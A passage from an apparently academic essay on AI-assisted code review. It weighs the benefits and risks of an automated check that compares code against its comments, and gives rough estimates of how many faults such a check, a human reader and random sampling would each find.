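The rows measure different things. OpenAI counts any code change that addresses a comment, while Zhong and colleagues count proposed code that developers adopted. OpenAI is also reporting on its own product. Acceptance also doesn't show that a finding was right. Code size and complexity increased more after developers adopted suggestions from AI agents than after they adopted suggestions from people.

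In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), developers most often declined to adopt an agent's review comment because they had made the design choice on purpose. Core developers gave 81 of the 112 replies citing this reason. The reviewing agents had no access to these developers' intentions. An intent comment could prevent some of these false alarms by recording the decision in advance, but only if the person writing it thinks to include the decision.

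### When a pass helps and when it misleads

Without an automated check, much AI-written code would get no review at all. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites studies showing that most pull requests by AI agents go unreviewed. Burns and colleagues add that people who do review large AI-written changes get tired and tend to trust the automation, so they miss subtle faults. A comment check needs few resources, and its flags refer to a sentence the person wrote. Someone who couldn't find the omission in the code can still understand a flag such as "The code never raises the ValueError you asked for." The check is less rigorous than a proof, but it doesn't require anyone to write or approve a formal contract.

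The main danger is that people read a pass as approval of the whole function. Trębacz reports that developers at OpenAI have begun to rely on the reviewer in this way. So far this seems to have done little harm, since Trębacz and colleagues have seen fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes. But a reviewer that looks for any fault covers more than a comment check, which can only find departures from the comment.

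A rough calculation shows when the danger outweighs the benefit. If a share k of faults contradict the comment, and the check has recall r on those, it finds a share k·r of all faults. A person who reads a share q of the functions and notices a share h of the faults in them finds q·h. Gaps in the prompt caused more than two fifths of the recognisable bugs that Yuan and colleagues collected, so k might be at most 0.6. Even with a recall of 0.99, the check would then find no more than about 59% of all faults. A person who only has time to read a tenth of the code would find far fewer, at most 10%. But someone who carefully reads a small, critical program might find more than 59%, and would miss more faults by letting the check replace that reading.

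The person can estimate what the check misses by reading a random sample of the functions that passed. If they read 300 and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the passed functions contain a fault they would notice. Reading the sample takes 25–75 hours at the earlier pace, however much code there is, and can also reveal intent gaps and unrequested behaviour. But it is unlikely to catch a rare deliberate fault. If one function in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it.
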